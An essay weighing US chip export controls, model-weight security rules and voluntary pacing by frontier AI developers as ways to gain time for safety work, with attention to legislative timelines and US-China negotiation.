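Slowing American companies would probably slow Chinese ones somewhat too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that it would, because American models would be less capable, which would presumably leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil or steal. The size of this effect is uncertain, and a government could not count on it if Chinese developers relied mainly on their own research.

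Domestic rules can also protect the American lead. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased model weights. A spy who copies the weights gets a finished model without the chips to train it, so one theft could erase months of the lead gained from export controls. Even a government that cared only about preserving its lead would have good reason to set strict security standards for American developers.

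### Acting without a law, and regulating later

Defenders of light regulation can reply that developers may use the time responsibly without a law, as they sometimes have. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023, when no competitor had an equally good public model. This example supports the second step of the argument. But the lead that mattered was over other American companies, and the chip controls were only five months old then.

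Amodei believes companies can also influence each other through what he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then often become interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), likes the method but objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices.

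This kind of influence works best for practices that require little sacrifice. A company that slows down alone may make the world less safe if a careless competitor takes its place. A commenter in StanislavKrym's thread illustrated this with an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if Anthropic builds the technology quickly and 60 percent if someone else does. On those numbers, quitting alone would make a good outcome less likely, even if the company that quits thinks the whole race is far too dangerous.

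Some critics see the voluntary steps as almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to a driver slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level, so the waits would add up to 84 days if each caused a full 14-day delay. His criticism is fair if the wait is meant as a safeguard, but probably too harsh if it is meant as an experiment, since a company can learn how to run a waiting period before a law requires a longer one.

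The White House accord of September 2026 has no penalties, so it does not solve the problem of competition either. The developers' leaders have since asked for coordinated limits, and Amodei has asked for a law, which weakens the claim that developers can manage without one.

Another reply is that a lead keeps later regulation possible. If China had caught up, Congress would find it much harder to slow American companies, so it could be sensible to secure the lead first and regulate once the dangers are clearer. This is a reasonable argument for delay if the government prepares in the meantime. It would need to know who is training the largest models, have staff who can evaluate them, and have legal powers ready to use.

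Time is also short. Even if the new Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on January 3, 2027, most of its measures would not start until July 2028. The 6 to 12 months Amodei estimated for a much more destructive swarm end in September 2027. A seven-month American lead would run out before the Act's 18-month preparation period ended, unless American developers kept advancing, in which case they would be training more dangerous models while the government prepared.

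### Conditions under which the combination would help

Chip denial can gain time only if it works at scale. A few tens of thousands of smuggled chips matter less than large legal sales or rented clusters. The government and AI developers would also need to prevent theft and limit distillation, or Chinese companies could get much of the benefit of American chips without having them.

American developers then need a reason to use their lead to improve safety. One company might do so voluntarily if it were far ahead of every rival, domestic and foreign. A group might do so under an agreement that its members could verify and that antitrust law allowed. Neither condition holds at present, so a common legal duty is the most reliable way to keep developers from using the extra time to compete with each other instead. The rules could still be light, covering only a few companies and requiring little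 paperwork, but they would have to be binding.

The lead must also be long enough to complete the safety work. If developers could solve the worst problems in a few months, a 12-month lead might be enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would make a large difference. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the United States could manage without an agreement with China. Nobody knows which estimate is right, and the disagreement matters more for policy than whether the measured gap is a month or two longer or shorter.

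If Lifland is right, chip denial helps mainly by influencing negotiations. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try hard for an international agreement. If China refused, he would fall back on slowing China down while American developers continued cautiously.

Anthropic views denial more favourably, arguing that a large lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Amodei's September essay proposed both cooperation and tighter chip controls. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry condemned the essay. An industry commentator quoted in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) said it was contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold the country back.

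Rivals can negotiate while restricting each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, while still banning sales of Blackwell chips to China. But a hotline requires little of either side. China would have far more reason to accept limits on training if Washington offered to ease the chip controls in return for inspections and accepted similar limits on American developers.
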